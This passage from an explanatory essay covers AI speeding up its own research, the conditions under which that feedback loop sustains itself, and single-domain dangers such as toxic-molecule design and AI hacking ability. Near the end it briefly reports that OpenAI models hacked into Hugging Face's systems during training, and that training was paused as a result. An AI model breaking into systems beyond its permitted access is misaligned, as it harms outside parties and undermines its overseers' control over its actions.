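Estimates of the acceleration depend heavily on where it starts. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the new trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it begins with the next model, Opus 4.6. The second estimate relies almost entirely on one unusually good model, Mythos Preview, which isn't enough to establish a lasting trend.

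Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its overall pace, but there may now be evidence of a larger change within the company. According to Globaia, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. METR reportedly estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. It would not have been surprised if the true factor was 1.3 or 3. This account is second-hand, the estimate is uncertain, and fast gains are easiest on well-specified tasks. The estimate is still a better measure of the effect on AI progress than the amount of code engineers produce.

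### When the loop sustains itself

Even a real doubling wouldn't show that progress will keep getting faster. A simple model makes the condition clearer. Suppose each generation of AI makes research m times faster than the last one did, but the next generation takes h times as much research because the easiest improvements are gone. If the first generation takes T months, generation n takes

T × (h / m)^(n−1) months

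Progress accelerates if m is greater than h and slows if m is smaller. In this invented example, T is 12 and m is 1.5.

| Extra research needed, h | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | 6.1 months |
| 1.8 | 12 months | 14.4 months | 17.3 months | 20.7 months |

In both rows AI makes research 50% faster with every generation, but in the second row the difficulty of the problems grows by more than that. Evidence that AI helps researchers is therefore not enough to show that the loop sustains itself. Researchers would also have to measure how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

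The pattern in the first row can't continue forever either, because it would produce an unlimited number of generations in 60 months. Experiments need chips, and chips don't become faster just because AI has better ideas. As with the enzyme experiments, the time each experiment takes would limit how short a generation could become.

### Danger from one domain

A system could cause great harm without speeding up AI research. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with a program that proposed molecules for new drugs and normally avoided toxic ones. They changed its scoring to reward toxicity, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The program had no general intelligence. It couldn't make the molecules, so a person would still have needed the skill, materials and equipment to turn a design into a weapon.

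Hacking involves fewer physical obstacles. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it reports that this length has risen rapidly and that recent models have exceeded the earlier trend. This shows how fast a dangerous ability can improve. But these are broad language models that can also do mathematics and answer legal questions, so the trend doesn't show whether a program trained only to hack would have improved as fast.

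The same ability can help defenders. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses in important software during the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its effort to find and repair them. People couldn't fix the weaknesses as quickly as the model found them. A sudden gain is more dangerous when attackers can use it at once and defenders need months to repair their systems.

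AI systems have already caused harm of this kind without a person choosing the target. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

None of this requires one system to outgrow the rest of the world, which was Hanson's standard for a local foom. An AI could shut down a country's hospitals and still be unable to run a factory or design a better chip. Governments would have to prepare for such an attack even if Hanson was right about how AI develops.

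A lead in AI research could bring one company closer to Hanson's standard, because its gains might spread to many domains, but rivals can accelerate too. Suppose one company is six months ahead and develops AI that doubles its research speed. Its rival reaches the same level six months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken a year at the old speed, so the gap in capability has doubled. From that point both companies work twice as fast, and the rival is still six months behind. The lead is decisive only if the leader can do something in those six months that the rival can't undo, or can stop the rival from following.

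AI companies can affect how quickly others follow by choosing what help their models give. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which describes new measures that make the model less effective when users ask for help developing the most advanced language models. Anthropic introduced them because recent models can accelerate their own development. Willison also quotes Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, who objected that a company calling for a slowdown should make sure its own staff can't use its best model either.
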